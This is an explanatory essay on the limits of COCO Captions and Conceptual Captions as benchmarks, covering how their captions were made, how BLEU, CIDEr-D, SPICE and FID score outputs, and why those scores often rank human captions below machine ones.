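# Why COCO and Conceptual Captions are weak benchmarks for multimodal generative models

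## What captioned images are used to test, and the objection to them

COCO Captions and Conceptual Captions are large collections of images, each paired with at least one short English sentence describing it. Their creators built them for automatic captioning, in which a program describes a picture. Researchers have since also used them to test programs that generate a picture from a sentence. Both collections serve as benchmarks, meaning that each team runs its model on the same inputs and reports the same kind of score so that readers can compare the results. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Variational Autoencoders*, Sejnova, Vavrecka and colleagues (2022) argued that datasets of this sort make poor benchmarks because it is hard to judge automatically whether a generated picture or sentence has the right meaning.

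### The models

A captioning model takes an image and writes a description of it, which helps with image search and gives screen readers text to read aloud to blind people. A text-to-image model makes an image from a written prompt. *Simulating the Real World* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys well-known examples, including DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1. Sejnova and colleagues had in mind multimodal variational autoencoders (multimodal VAEs), which can generate text from images and images from text.

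An ordinary VAE has two neural networks: an encoder that compresses an input, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers (strictly, a spread of likely lists), and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the list. A multimodal VAE has an encoder and a decoder for each kind of data, and all of them use the same lists. A user can therefore encode a photograph and decode it as text, or encode a sentence and decode it as an image. The user can also pick a list at random and decode it both ways, and the sentence should then describe the picture. In *A survey of multimodal deep generative models*, Suzuki and Matsuo (2022) point out that different kinds of data often don't correspond one to one. For example, countless views of a beach go with the same sound of waves. Similarly, many different photographs can fit the same sentence.

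Suzuki and Matsuo reserve the name "multimodal generative model" for systems with a shared space like this. Common usage also includes captioning and text-to-image models, which only translate one way, and newer "unified" models, which can answer a single question with text and images together. *UEval* (2026) tests nine of these unified models.

### The two datasets

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to write five captions for each photograph. The dataset has just over a million captions, and 5,000 of the test images have forty each.

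Conceptual Captions has far more images than COCO but only one caption for each. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) gathered about 3.3 million images from the web, including cartoons and product shots as well as ordinary photographs. A program then turned the text that web pages already attached to each image into a caption of about ten words.

### How a program marks the answers

To score a model automatically, a benchmark needs inputs, a record of what counts as correct, and a rule that a program can apply. A multiple-choice exam has all three, and its marking is uncontroversial. Chen and colleagues built the nearest equivalent for captions. They release the test images, keep the captions for those images private so that nobody can tune a model to them, and run a server that scores what teams upload. The dataset page for Google's *Conceptual Captions* describes a similar competition, with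 about 12,500 hidden examples.

There is no single right caption for a picture, or right picture for a caption. Researchers work around this problem in three ways.

**Comparing texts.** The model captions an image, and a program measures how far the wording overlaps with the reference captions, the ones that the dataset stores as correct. The COCO server computes four scores of this reference-based type:

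- BLEU is the share of the generated caption's word sequences that also turn up in a reference, with a penalty for captions that are too short.
- ROUGE-L rests on the longest string of words that two captions have in the same order, gaps allowed.
- METEOR pairs the words off one by one, lets synonyms and different endings of a word count as matches, and deducts marks when the matches lie scattered.
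- CIDEr-D counts shared word sequences and gives rare ones more weight, so that "on a" earns next to nothing and "fire hydrant" a good deal.

Captioning papers still report results this way. *SAVERA* (2026), for instance, uses Conceptual Captions for training and reports BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr scores on 5,000 COCO images.

To test text-to-image models, researchers use the captions as inputs and the photographs as the reference. They typically take a random sample of 30,000 COCO images, choose one caption from each, and have the model generate an image for every caption. They then compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the set of generated images is from a set of real ones by comparing summary statistics of the features that Inception V3, an image-recognition network, extracts from each set. A lower FID is better. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026)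 follows this protocol and reports an FID of 18.74 for its larger model. *AdaGen* (2026) reports FID on both COCO and Conceptual Captions.

The reference images used to score a model can also change from paper to paper. *FisherDistill* (2026) concerns distillation, in which a fast model learns to imitate a slower "teacher". It measures FID against 40,504 real COCO photographs, whereas an earlier method, 1.x-Distill, used pictures that the teacher had generated. Both methods take their prompts from COCO, but the FID for 1.x-Distill measures distance from another model's output.

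FID also never compares an image with its own caption, so shuffling the generated images among the prompts would not change the score. It can show whether the images as a group resemble COCO photographs, but it has very little to do with semantic evaluation, which judges whether an output has the right content rather than whether it looks or reads well.

**Matching images with texts.** Many text-to-image papers therefore add a second score for how well an image matches its text. CLIPScore uses the CLIP model to estimate this match without reference captions. *WaDi* (2026) uses FID to measure image fidelity and a CLIP score to measure agreement with the prompt, both on COCO. For the CLIP score, the dataset supplies only the prompt, and the scoring is done by another neural network that makes its own mistakes.

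Retrieval tests treat the dataset's own image-caption pairs as the correct answers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes the usual test, in which a model receives a caption and ranks a large pool of images, or receives an image and ranks captions. Recall@K is the share of searches in which the top K results include the item that the dataset pairs with the query. These tests draw on the same captions, but they mostly evaluate models that rank existing material rather than generate anything.

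*Unison* (2026) classes COCO Captions, FID and CLIPScore as earlier work and describes a move towards tests of composition and meaning. However, the earlier approach continues in *SAVERA*, *FisherDistill* and *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion*, all from November 2026.

### The objection

Sejnova and colleagues first posted their paper on multimodal VAEs in September 2022 and last revised it in September 2024. It offers software for comparing these models and a synthetic dataset of simple shapes, CdSprites+, for testing them. Its review of the available data includes one paragraph objecting to COCO and Conceptual Captions. Sejnova and colleagues grant that captioned real-world photographs can give an idea of how a model would do on real-world data, but they rule out using them for "deeper analysis and comparison of the models". They write that the captions are very noisy, subjective and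 biased, or require common sense, which makes it difficult to automate the semantic evaluation of what a model generates.

"Difficult" is much weaker than "impossible". They also define none of the four complaints and give examples for only two, so readers have to partly infer what the complaints mean.

Noise is variation in wording that carries no information about the picture. The examples given are typos, wrong grammar and many synonyms. If a reference caption has "couch" and the model writes "sofa", BLEU counts the word as a mismatch. A typo is a mistake that an editor could correct, but a caption with "sofa" is already correct, and the fault lies with a metric that rewards only identical words. METEOR, which allows for synonyms, already fixes some of this without changing the data.

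A caption is subjective to the extent that it depends on who wrote it. Chen and colleagues found that people use the word "bright" inconsistently. Many leave it out even when it fits the photograph they are describing, so a model makes no error by either including or omitting it. Correcting the captions would not help, because none of them is wrong.

A dataset is biased if, across the dataset as a whole, some things appear together, or some people are described in a particular way, more often than they should be. Sharma and colleagues suspected that COCO images of a child sitting at a table also show cake. They blamed such correlations when models trained on COCO mentioned a birthday cake in captions for pictures without one. The training captions could each be accurate and still lead to this error. Sejnova and colleagues do not specify which biases they mean, and they could equally mean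 social bias.

The last complaint is that checking a caption can depend on common sense, or knowledge that is not in the image. Sejnova and colleagues give the examples "piercing eyes", "clouds in the sky" and "powdered with sugar", but don't identify the dataset that any of them came from. "Powdered with sugar" is the best example, because a white dusting on a cake could look the same if it were flour, and people assume it is sugar because they know about cakes. "Piercing eyes" is a figure of speech and could as easily go under subjectivity. "Clouds in the sky" seems a weak example, since clouds are visible and a program can learn to detect them.

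Human graders get past this last difficulty by using common sense, which a simple scoring program lacks. Sharma and colleagues asked professional raters to mark captions as GOOD or BAD using "just common-sense judgment", without defining either word.

Sejnova and colleagues describe both COCO and Conceptual Captions as real-world images with "human-made annotations", but this is correct only for COCO. In *Conceptual Captions*, Google's announcement of the dataset, Sharma and Soricut (2018) wrote that "no human annotators were involved in its creation". That is incomplete too, because the captions derive from alt text, the image description in a web page's code. People wrote this text for their own websites, and a program then filtered and rewrote it. Sharma and colleagues also used human judgements to clean the test portion of the data, though not the training or validation portions. The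 word "noise" can therefore cover different faults, since instructions that would prevent a paid describer's typos would not stop a rewriting program from garbling a phrase.

More seriously, Sejnova and colleagues ran no experiments on COCO or Conceptual Captions. They trained four VAEs on CdSprites+, CelebA (celebrity portraits with lists of attributes) and MNIST-SVHN (pairs of digit images), with checks on a few other datasets. They did not count the typos in COCO or test a score on its captions. The table of benchmarks in the 2022 version marks CelebA and CUB, a set of captioned bird photographs, as ambiguous to evaluate, but omits COCO and Conceptual Captions.

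Some of the reluctance to use real-world data also came from the limits of the models available at the time. The 2022 version describes the CUB photographs as too complex for the best multimodal VAEs to generate, and says real-world datasets in general are hard to reconstruct and hard to evaluate. The objection about reconstruction does not apply to a model like FLUX.1. The paper also calls CdSprites+ a diagnostic tool and encourages VAE researchers to continue training on real-world datasets alongside it.

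Recent work on multimodal VAEs has made little use of the two datasets. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on synthetic digits, bird photographs and celebrity faces, and *Hölder++* (2026) uses much the same kinds of data. COCO matters far more to people who build captioning and text-to-image models, whom Sejnova and colleagues were not addressing. Judging whether the objection applies to their work requires other evidence, starting with how different people describe the same photograph.

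## COCO Captions: how far people agree when they describe the same picture

### The instructions

COCO's photographs come from searches for pairs of 80 kinds of object, and for various types of scene, which produced pictures with several things in them. Chen and colleagues recruited their workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them each photograph beside a text box and seven instructions:

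- Describe all the important parts of the scene.
- Do not start with "There is".
- Do not describe unimportant details.
- Do not describe what might have happened before or might happen later.
- Do not describe what a person might say.
- Do not give people proper names.
- Write at least eight words.

The workers wrote independently of one another, and the test images with forty captions instead of five are a random sample.

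The bans on names, speech and guesses about the past or future keep out material that nobody could check against the picture. But workers had to decide for themselves what was "important", because COCO's instructions don't mention what the captions are for. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* that what counts as a good caption depends on its purpose. A description for a blind reader has to replace the image, while a newspaper caption usually adds to it. Without a stated purpose, two workers can both follow the instructions even if only one of them mentions a dog in the corner.

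Some captions are bad. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, found a "non-negligible number of noisy captions" in COCO, which they blamed on spammers. They also often found adjectives such as "very nice" and "cute", and suspected that workers had added them to reach the eight-word minimum. An editor could fix these captions. Other differences come from gaps in the instructions. For example, some workers mention that a photograph is black and white while others don't, and either choice is acceptable.

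### How BLEU and CIDEr-D compare captions

BLEU rests on the share of a caption's word sequences that also occur in a reference. The program counts them separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and the share for length n is the precision Pₙ. The program also "clips" the count: a sequence earns credit only as many times as it occurs in any single reference, so a caption that reads "the the the" gets credit for one "the" if no reference has more than one. The precisions then go into a geometric mean:

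BLEU-N = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The factor b penalizes short captions. It is 1 if the generated text is longer than the reference text and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the generated text and r is the length of the references. When an image has several references, the program calculates r using the one closest in length to the generated caption.

Berger and colleagues give three valid captions of one image from another dataset, Crossmodal-3600. Suppose a model wrote one of them, "Lego figures in the middle of the desert", and the other two, "A pyramid with statues of ancient kings" and "Some people and a dog in front of an old monument", are the references. Of the model's eight words, only "in" and "of" occur in a reference, so P₁ is 2/8, or 0.25. None of the caption's seven two-word sequences occurs in a reference, so P₂ is 0. The reference closest in length has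 seven words, fewer than the caption's eight, so b is 1. BLEU-1 is therefore 0.25, and BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are all 0.

This valid caption scores zero on its own. COCO's server adds up the counts over all images before it computes the precisions, so one such caption doesn't reduce a model's whole score to zero, but it still adds seven two-word, six three-word and five four-word sequences to the totals, none of which match.

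Shared wording can also make captions of different pictures look similar. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares two COCO captions of different photographs, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". Both contain the five-word phrase "standing on top of a". If the giraffe caption is the model's output and the girl caption is the only reference, the precisions for sequences of one to four words are 6/9, 4/8, 3/7 and 2/6, the length penalty is about 0.89, and BLEU-4 is about 0.42. By contrast, two COCO captions of the same pan of vegetables, "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it", have no words in common.

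CIDEr-D reduces the credit for stock phrases by giving each sequence a weight. For a sequence w in a sentence s, the weight is:

g(w, s) = (share of the sequences in s that are w) × log(N / N_w)

Here N is the number of images in the dataset and N_w is the number of images with w in at least one reference. A word that appears in the references for every image has a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. If "of" appeared in the references for half of all images and "desert" for one in a thousand, their logarithms would be about 0.7 and 6.9. The next step multiplies the caption's weight by the reference's, so a match on "desert" would count about a hundred times as much as a match on "of".

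The program then compares the generated caption c with each reference s, separately for each sequence length:

sim(c, s) = Σ min(g(w, c), g(w, s)) × g(w, s) / (‖g(c)‖ × ‖g(s)‖)

The sum runs over all sequences of that length, and ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of a sentence's squared weights. Identical sentences get 1 and sentences with nothing in common get 0. Next comes a penalty for a difference in length of d words, then an average over the m references:

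CIDEr-Dₙ = (10 / m) × Σ e^(−d²/72) × sim(c, s)

The final score is the plain average of CIDEr-Dₙ for n from one to four, so the maximum is 10. Papers usually multiply it by 100, which turns 0.854 into 85.4. The length penalty is mild for small differences, but it reduces the credit for a caption twelve words longer than its reference to 14%.

In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh introduced the length penalty and the clipping (the "min" in the formula) because long captions that repeated high-confidence words could get inflated scores under their original metric. They also stopped treating forms such as "fish" and "fishes" as the same word, so that models would have to use the correct form. As a result, "dogs" in a caption gets no credit for matching "dog" in a reference.

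The Lego caption scores poorly here too. Its only matches are "in" and "of", which have little weight, and all its longer sequences score zero.

### A person's caption, scored like a machine's

Chen and colleagues collected one more human caption for each test image and scored it on the evaluation server as if a model had written it, to find out how well a person would do.

| Score | 5 references | 40 references |
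|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.663 | 0.880 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.217 | 0.471 |
| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.335 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.854 | 0.910 |

About a third of the words in a human caption appear in none of the five reference captions for the same image. With forty references instead of five, BLEU-4 for human captions more than doubles, even though the captions are no better. The two columns use different sets of images, but the 5,000 images in the right-hand column are a random sample, so the extra references must account for nearly all of the increase.

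A caption can reach the maximum CIDEr-D score of 10 only if every reference is the same sentence, so people's score of 0.854 does not by itself show poor agreement. *Show and Tell* (2016), a paper on Google's captioning system, lists a CIDEr score of 5.1 for a random baseline on COCO and 85.4 for people. The corresponding BLEU-4 scores are 4.6 and 21.7. People's captions of the same picture therefore have a good deal in common, and CIDEr separates them from unrelated text much more sharply than BLEU does.

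COCO's workers agree with each other about as much as the people who captioned similar datasets. In *Cross-validating Image Description Datasets and Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Gaizauskas took eight datasets, held out each human caption in turn and scored it against the others for the same image. COCO scored slightly higher on every metric than Flickr30k, a similar collection of Flickr photographs. Plain CIDEr was around 0.9 to 1.1 on a ten-point scale for most of the datasets.

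The exceptions suggest that instructions matter. In the VLT2K dataset, the first sentence of each description covers the main action in the picture, and agreement on that sentence was about 1.4. Abstract Scenes is a set of clip-art pictures whose describers deliberately covered different aspects of each one, and agreement there was below 0.4. The pictures also differ between these datasets, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. But a narrower instruction than "describe the important parts" would probably have made COCO's references more alike, though they would also have covered less of each picture.

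### Why true words go unmatched

Chen and colleagues also built a simple model of how people choose words. Let p be the probability that a person uses a certain word when the thing it refers to is in the picture, and let k be the number of reference captions. They assume that p is the same for every picture with the thing in it, that people choose their words independently, and that nobody uses the word when the thing is absent.

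Now treat one more human caption as a prediction. Recall is the share of the word's uses in the references that the new caption repeats. Precision is the share of its uses in the new captions that a reference supports, with each supported use counted once for every reference that has the word. If q is the probability that the thing is in a picture, the expected numbers per picture are:

- uses of the word in the references: kpq
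- matches between the new caption and a reference: kp²q
- uses in the new caption that no reference supports: qp(1 − p)^k

Dividing the matches by the uses in the references gives a recall of p. Dividing them by the sum of matches and unsupported uses gives the precision, and q cancels out:

precision = pk / (pk + (1 − p)^k)

If people use a word only a fifth of the time (p = 0.2) and there are four references, recall is 0.2 and precision is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8⁴) = 0.8 / 1.21, or about 0.66. Precision is lower without the weighting, because the chance that none of the four references has the word is 0.8⁴, or 41%. For a word with p = 0.9, recall is 0.9 and precision is 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.1⁴), or 0.99997.

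Under the model's assumption that people use words truthfully, all of those unsupported uses are correct, but a reference-based score would still count them as errors. The curve fits the COCO data closely, though not perfectly. "Elephant" and "tennis" have a high p, while verbs and adjectives tend to have a low one. Chen and colleagues explain the low values by noting that people often leave out attributes and may use synonyms. In Sejnova and colleagues' terms, leaving out attributes is subjectivity and using synonyms is noise. The model combines the two in a single number, so it can't show which matters more.

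Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy that would work without changing the captions. Since human recall for a word stays the same however many reference captions there are, a benchmark could set a captioning model to the same recall as people and compare its precision with theirs.

### What human judges preferred

If the scores undervalue people's captions, human judges should rank those captions higher than the scores do, and in the 2015 COCO captioning challenge they did. According to *Show and Tell*, human captions came sixth by CIDEr and 13th out of 16 by BLEU-4, but the judges put them clearly first. The judges rated 64% of the human captions as good as or better than another human caption, compared with 27% for the best machine entry. They considered only 35% of the human captions similar to a human description of the same image, so even the judges often saw two people's captions as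 different.

Anderson and colleagues designed SPICE, a score that ranked the human captions first in the same challenge. A program turns each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations, such as "girl", "girl is young" and "girl on court". It then measures how far the generated caption's list overlaps with the combined list from the references, counting synonyms as matches. Across the 15 entries and the human captions, SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with the judges' overall preference, against 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. BLEU-4 was negatively correlated (−0.63) with how detailed the judges found the captions. Every score used the same photographs and references, so the difference was entirely due to the scoring method. SPICE's advantage shrinks when grading single captions instead of whole systems. On another dataset, Flickr8k, its correlation with human grades was 0.45,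 against 0.44 for CIDEr.

Six years later, Kasai and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger models, though these are now long out of date too. They took 500 COCO test images, each with one human caption and captions from four models, and shuffled the captions so that graders didn't know which was which. Four of the authors graded the captions using a written rubric called THumB. It scores precision (how accurate the caption is) and recall (how much of the salient content it covers), each from 1 to 5. The overall grade is the average of the two, minus penalties for poor English, wordiness or offensive language.

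| Captions | Precision | Recall | Overall | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 26.2 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 33.3 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 32.3 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 31.6 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 28.4 | 110.7 |

The graders ranked the human captions first out of five sets. BLEU ranked them last, and CIDEr ranked them fourth, less than a point ahead of the weakest model. On the public COCO leaderboard, which ranks by CIDEr, the human entry was 250th. SPICE, which had succeeded in 2015, now ranked the human captions fourth too. Yet all three metrics ranked the four models in the same order as the graders did. The metrics worked reasonably well for comparing similar systems but failed when one set of captions was of a different kind.

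One photograph shows a burst fire hydrant with a rainbow in the spray. Two models wrote nearly the same caption, but one had the hydrant "spewing" water and the other "spraying" it. The graders gave both captions 5 for precision but only 3 for recall, because neither mentions the rainbow. Their CIDEr scores, however, differed by 66 points (139.2 and 205.2). The human caption does mention the rainbow and got 5 for both precision and recall, but its CIDEr score was only 120.5.

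The study's results somewhat overstate the quality of COCO's own captions. Kasai and colleagues wanted to measure a person who makes a reasonable effort, which is a fair aim, so they replaced the human caption for the 13% of images where the original would have had an overall grade below 4. Keeping the originals probably wouldn't have reversed the ranking. If the replacements were about as good as the other human captions, the discarded ones would have needed an average grade of about 2.2 to lower the human average to VinVL-large's.

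Three of the four models had also been tuned to maximise CIDEr, which may explain some of their lead on that score. The rubric still relies on judgment. One human caption got full marks for calling a meal a traditional Thanksgiving dinner, a detail that Kasai and colleagues acknowledge stands out mainly to North Americans.

Models still commonly score above humans on CIDEr. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans*, a thesis posted in May 2026, reports 144.2 for its captioning model GRIT on COCO's usual 5,000 test images, and 143.3 for an earlier model, SimVLM. Kasai and colleagues' human score of 111.5 comes from 500 of those images, with four references each, so the comparison is only approximate. GRIT's lead of about thirty points is not evidence that it describes pictures better than people do, since VinVL-large had a similar lead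 but got worse grades than the human captions.

Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure how close a caption comes to what most people would write, not its accuracy or completeness. They warned that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". A low score for mentioning the rainbow is correct by CIDEr's standard, because most describers left it out.

### Adding more references

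Automatic scores can agree with human judges more often when they have more than five reference captions per photograph. Vedantam and colleagues tested this by collecting 120 captions for each of 50 photographs. Their judges saw a reference and two candidate captions, without the photograph, and picked the candidate that was more similar to the reference. The candidate picked most often across many references was the "consensus" choice, and the study measured how often an automatic score picked the same one. For ROUGE-1, which counts single words, agreement rose from 63% with one reference to 77% with five. It kept rising until about fifty references, as did agreement for a single-word version of CIDEr. Conceptual Captions has only one caption per image, the number at which agreement was lowest in this test.

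Vedantam and colleagues then built two test sets with fifty captions per image, one of 1,000 photographs and one of 500 clip-art scenes. With 48 references, CIDEr matched the judges' choice 84% of the time. When people and CIDEr each had 24 references, people matched the consensus on 90% of the photograph pairs and CIDEr matched it on 82%. These results encouraged COCO's makers to collect their forty-caption set.

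How much the extra references help depends on the kind of mistake. When one of the two candidates described a different photograph, CIDEr with 48 references was right 99.7% of the time. When both were human captions of the right photograph, it was right 71.8% of the time, and Anderson and colleagues measured only 61.9% with five references. Guessing would give 50%. A program can easily spot a caption that belongs to another picture, but choosing between two correct captions is much harder, and it is doubtful that a benchmark should rank them.

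Extra references also make BLEU less reliable, because a word sequence counts as a match if it appears in any of them. Wang and Gaizauskas found that the median BLEU score for human captions in the fifty-caption photograph set was a perfect 1.00. When they used only five captions per image, scores fell back to the range of other datasets. They advise against using BLEU with large reference sets because so many matches occur by chance. Vedantam and colleagues also found that BLEU-1 agreed less with people's judgments as they added references.

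CIDEr-D avoids this by averaging over the references, but averaging lowers the scores of unusual captions. A caption that is identical to one reference and shares nothing with the rest scores 10/5, or 2, with five references, but 10/40, or 0.25, with forty. More references give a better estimate of the typical caption, but they may not help a correct caption that is untypical. Chen and colleagues' word-choice model has a similar limit. With forty references, precision for the word with p = 0.2 rises from 0.66 to almost 1, but recall stays at 0.2, because adding references doesn't make a person more likely to use the word.

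Collecting forty captions per image is also expensive. The forty-caption set took 200,060 captions for 5,000 images, nearly half as many captions as the whole training set has for its 82,783 images. Covering all 40,775 test images this way would take about 1.6 million. *nocaps novel object captioning at scale*, a later benchmark, compromises with ten references for each of its 15,100 images, plus an eleventh human caption as a baseline for models to beat.

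### What captioning papers report

Researchers most often use the same scores that underrate people. In a survey published in its final form in November 2025, Berger and colleagues found 71 different automatic scores in 314 captioning papers from 15 conferences and journals. Five have dominated since 2015: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. Alternatives had begun to become more common by the end of the survey period in 2024, but *From Pixels to Prompts*, from May 2026, still lists the same five as the typical way to evaluate models on COCO.

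Human grading has become rarer. Every paper from 2010 to 2014 included it, but only 94 of all 314 papers did. Of those 94, 19 reported whether their differences were statistically significant and six reported how far the graders agreed.

Berger and colleagues compared 15 individual scores with human grades on five sets of captions. On the THumB grades, where 100 would be perfect correlation, BLEU-4 reached 10.4, SPICE 21.0 and CIDEr 22.4. CLIPScore, which uses no reference captions, reached 31.9, and the best single score, BLIP2Score, reached 44.9. But on Polaris, a much larger set of grades, CIDEr (52.1) was slightly ahead of CLIPScore (51.5).

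A more demanding test measured how often each metric scored a human-corrected version of a machine caption higher than the original. BLEU-4 did so 49.8% of the time, no better than chance, CIDEr 54.3%, and CLIPScore 80.8%. Many of the images came from COCO, so a program can often detect a factual error in a caption of a COCO photograph, but apparently not by counting the words that caption shares with others.

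Berger and colleagues also built a combined score, EnsembEval, by fitting a weighted sum of nine existing scores to human grades from Polaris. It had the highest correlation on all five sets. They found that in many of the cases where EnsembEval did better than its component scores, the references had left something out. In one, a model correctly mentioned a blanket that was in none of the references. The caption got a low reference-based score and a high BLIP2Score, while the human grade and EnsembEval were both in between.

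The combination reached 46.6 on THumB, only 1.7 points above BLIP2Score alone. A similar combination of just the five dominant scores reached 23.1, barely better than CIDEr alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding scores that use the image or are trained on human grades.

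## Conceptual Captions: web text cleaned into captions

Conceptual Captions has only one caption per image, so its references can't conflict with each other as COCO's do. But that caption began as alt text on a web page, not as a description written for a benchmark. A program filtered the alt text and rewrote what remained.

### From five billion images to 3.3 million

Google's program processed more than five billion images from about a billion English web pages. Sharma and Soricut reported that it rejected 99.94% of the images. It worked in five steps, and each percentage below is a share of the candidates that reached that step.

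| Step | What a candidate needs in order to pass | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters | JPEG format, over 400 pixels each way, no side more than twice the other, nothing pornographic | over 65% |
| Text filters | alt text that looks like a proper sentence or phrase | about 97% |
| Match check | at least one word that matches a label for the image | about 60% |
| Hypernymization | enough text left after the program replaces or deletes names | about 20% |
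| Rare concepts | only concepts with more than 100 mentions | about 45% |

Together, these shares would leave about nine million pairs, not 3.3 million, so at least one step must have removed considerably more pairs than its rounded figure suggests.

The text filters do most of the cleaning. Sharma and colleagues used software to tag each word's part of speech, then dropped any alt text that lacked a noun, a preposition or a determiner (a word like "the"), such as "Ferrari dice". The program also dropped text with too many capitals or repeated words, text with strongly positive or negative sentiment, and text with any word that occurs fewer than five times in English Wikipedia. It trimmed stock phrases such as "click to enlarge picture".

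These tests make the captions better reference answers. Typos and wrong grammar are two of the three examples of noise that Sejnova and colleagues give, and most typos would fail the Wikipedia test. The sentiment filter should also remove some opinionated captions. However, these tests check only the text, so a fluent sentence about the wrong picture would pass them all.

The match check is the only step that compares the text with the image. An image classifier with around 100,000 possible labels gave each picture between five and twenty, and the program kept the pair if any label matched a word in the alt text. "The meaning of life" passed the grammar filters but failed this check. Because one match is enough, a caption can pass even if it gets the main subject wrong. Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues (2020) mention the caption "horses in a field" on a picture of donkeys in *Clue*, a study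 of how captions relate to their images. Such a caption could pass on the word "field" alone.

The last step keeps about 16,000 concepts and drops every pair that mentions a rarer one. Google's two published accounts conflict on what this removed. *Creating Conceptual Captions* lists "baguette", "bridle" and "funnel" among the concepts dropped, while Sharma and Soricut's announcement lists them among those retained. In either case, removing rare concepts makes the data easier to learn from and the test less demanding, because fewer examples reveal whether a model can recognize unusual objects.

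### What happens to a name

Hypernymization changes the captions more than any other step. Most of the alt texts that reached this step contained proper names, and a model can rarely tell a person's name from a picture. When Sharma and colleagues trained a model on alt text with the names left in, it described a photograph of the singer Jimmy Barnes in Sydney as Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards.

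To prevent this, the program finds each name, looks it up in Google's Knowledge Graph (a database of people, places and things) and substitutes the general word listed there. It also deletes dates, numbers, many locations, and modifiers such as "Italian" in "Italian cuisine". In Google's example, the program replaces Priyanka Chopra's name and her old Miss World title in the alt text with the single word "actor", which leaves "actor on the red carpet".

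Often more than one general word would be true. Chopra is both an actor and a former beauty queen, so a different database or rule could have produced a different and equally true reference. Nebbia and Kovashka (2023), in *Hypernymization of named entity-rich captions for grounding-based multi-modal pretraining*, built a similar system for captions from Wikipedia and The New York Times and considered two rules for choosing the word. The first takes the most specific category on record, which turns Curtly Ambrose into "cricketer". The second takes the narrowest category that all his recorded types share, which turns him into "thing". They preferred the first rule. They also point out that a name stays in the caption if the software misses it, and that the database may have no entry for a name the software recognizes only in part.

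The rewritten caption is better because it no longer has a name that a model couldn't be expected to know. But the picture doesn't show that the person is an actor either. A model can only guess that from the red carpet and the clothes, and a politician or a singer might be dressed the same way.

The program also deletes details that would be easy to check. It changed an alt text that began "Two sculptures by artist Duncan McKellar" to "sculptures by person adorn trees outside the derelict offices". This removed the number of sculptures, which anyone could check by counting, but kept "by person", which is almost uninformative.

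Sometimes the rewritten caption is not coherent English. Alikhani and colleagues give the example "actor in retail at the mother", which was probably a sensible phrase before the program replaced or deleted parts of it. The grammar filters run before the rewriting, so they couldn't catch this.

Suppose Chopra's photograph shows her in a long gown, and the only reference is "actor on the red carpet". One model correctly writes "a woman posing in a long gown", but this caption shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero on BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr-D. Another model writes "actor on the film set", which is wrong about the place. Three of its five words and two of its four two-word sequences match the reference, so its BLEU-1 is 0.60 and its BLEU-2 is √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.55.

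The correct caption scores higher if it mentions the carpet. "A woman in a gown on a red carpet" matches the reference on three of its nine words and one of its eight two-word sequences, for a BLEU-2 of 0.20, which is still well below the wrong caption's score. CIDEr-D might rank the two correctly, because "actor" is one of the most common concepts in the dataset and so has little weight.

The scores are partly at fault because they don't account for the fact that an actor in a gown may be a woman. Having a single reference also contributes. If five people had described the photograph, as in COCO, one of them would very likely have written "woman". The third cause, hypernymization, is specific to this dataset. It inserts a word that a stranger describing the picture might never choose.

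### What the raters checked

Sharma and Soricut put the dataset's accuracy at about 90%, based on human ratings of a random sample of 4,000 pairs from the test portion. Three professional raters marked each pair GOOD or BAD. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left both words undefined, because an ordinary user wouldn't accept somebody else's definition.

At least one rater chose GOOD for 96.9% of the captions, at least two did for 90.3% (the published 90%), and all three did for 78.5%. The raters disagreed on 18% of the captions, a high rate for a question with two answers. If the training captions match the sample in quality, most raters would reject about 320,000 of them.

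Another Google team later studied what people mean when they answer this kind of question. In *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers "Is this a good caption for the image?" about tens of thousands of machine-written captions and collected ten ratings for each. The answers were fairly stable. When different people rated 509 of the captions four weeks later, 85% of the average scores changed by no more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

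Even a stable yes-or-no answer to whether a caption is "good" can combine several different judgments. Levinboim and colleagues therefore had professional raters judge separately whether a caption was correct and whether it would help somebody who couldn't see the image. "Person in a sport event" can be correct but of little help. They warn that the single question may give it much the same score as "Ice hockey player celebrates his goal against sports team". Hypernymization makes specific captions vague in this way, and the single question may not detect the lost detail.

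The volunteers also accepted captions that went beyond visible facts. For one photograph, "this is a picture of a yacht" scored 0.75, and "the yacht is a great place to take a rest" scored 0.875. This is only one example, but the higher score went to an opinion that no program could check against the photograph.

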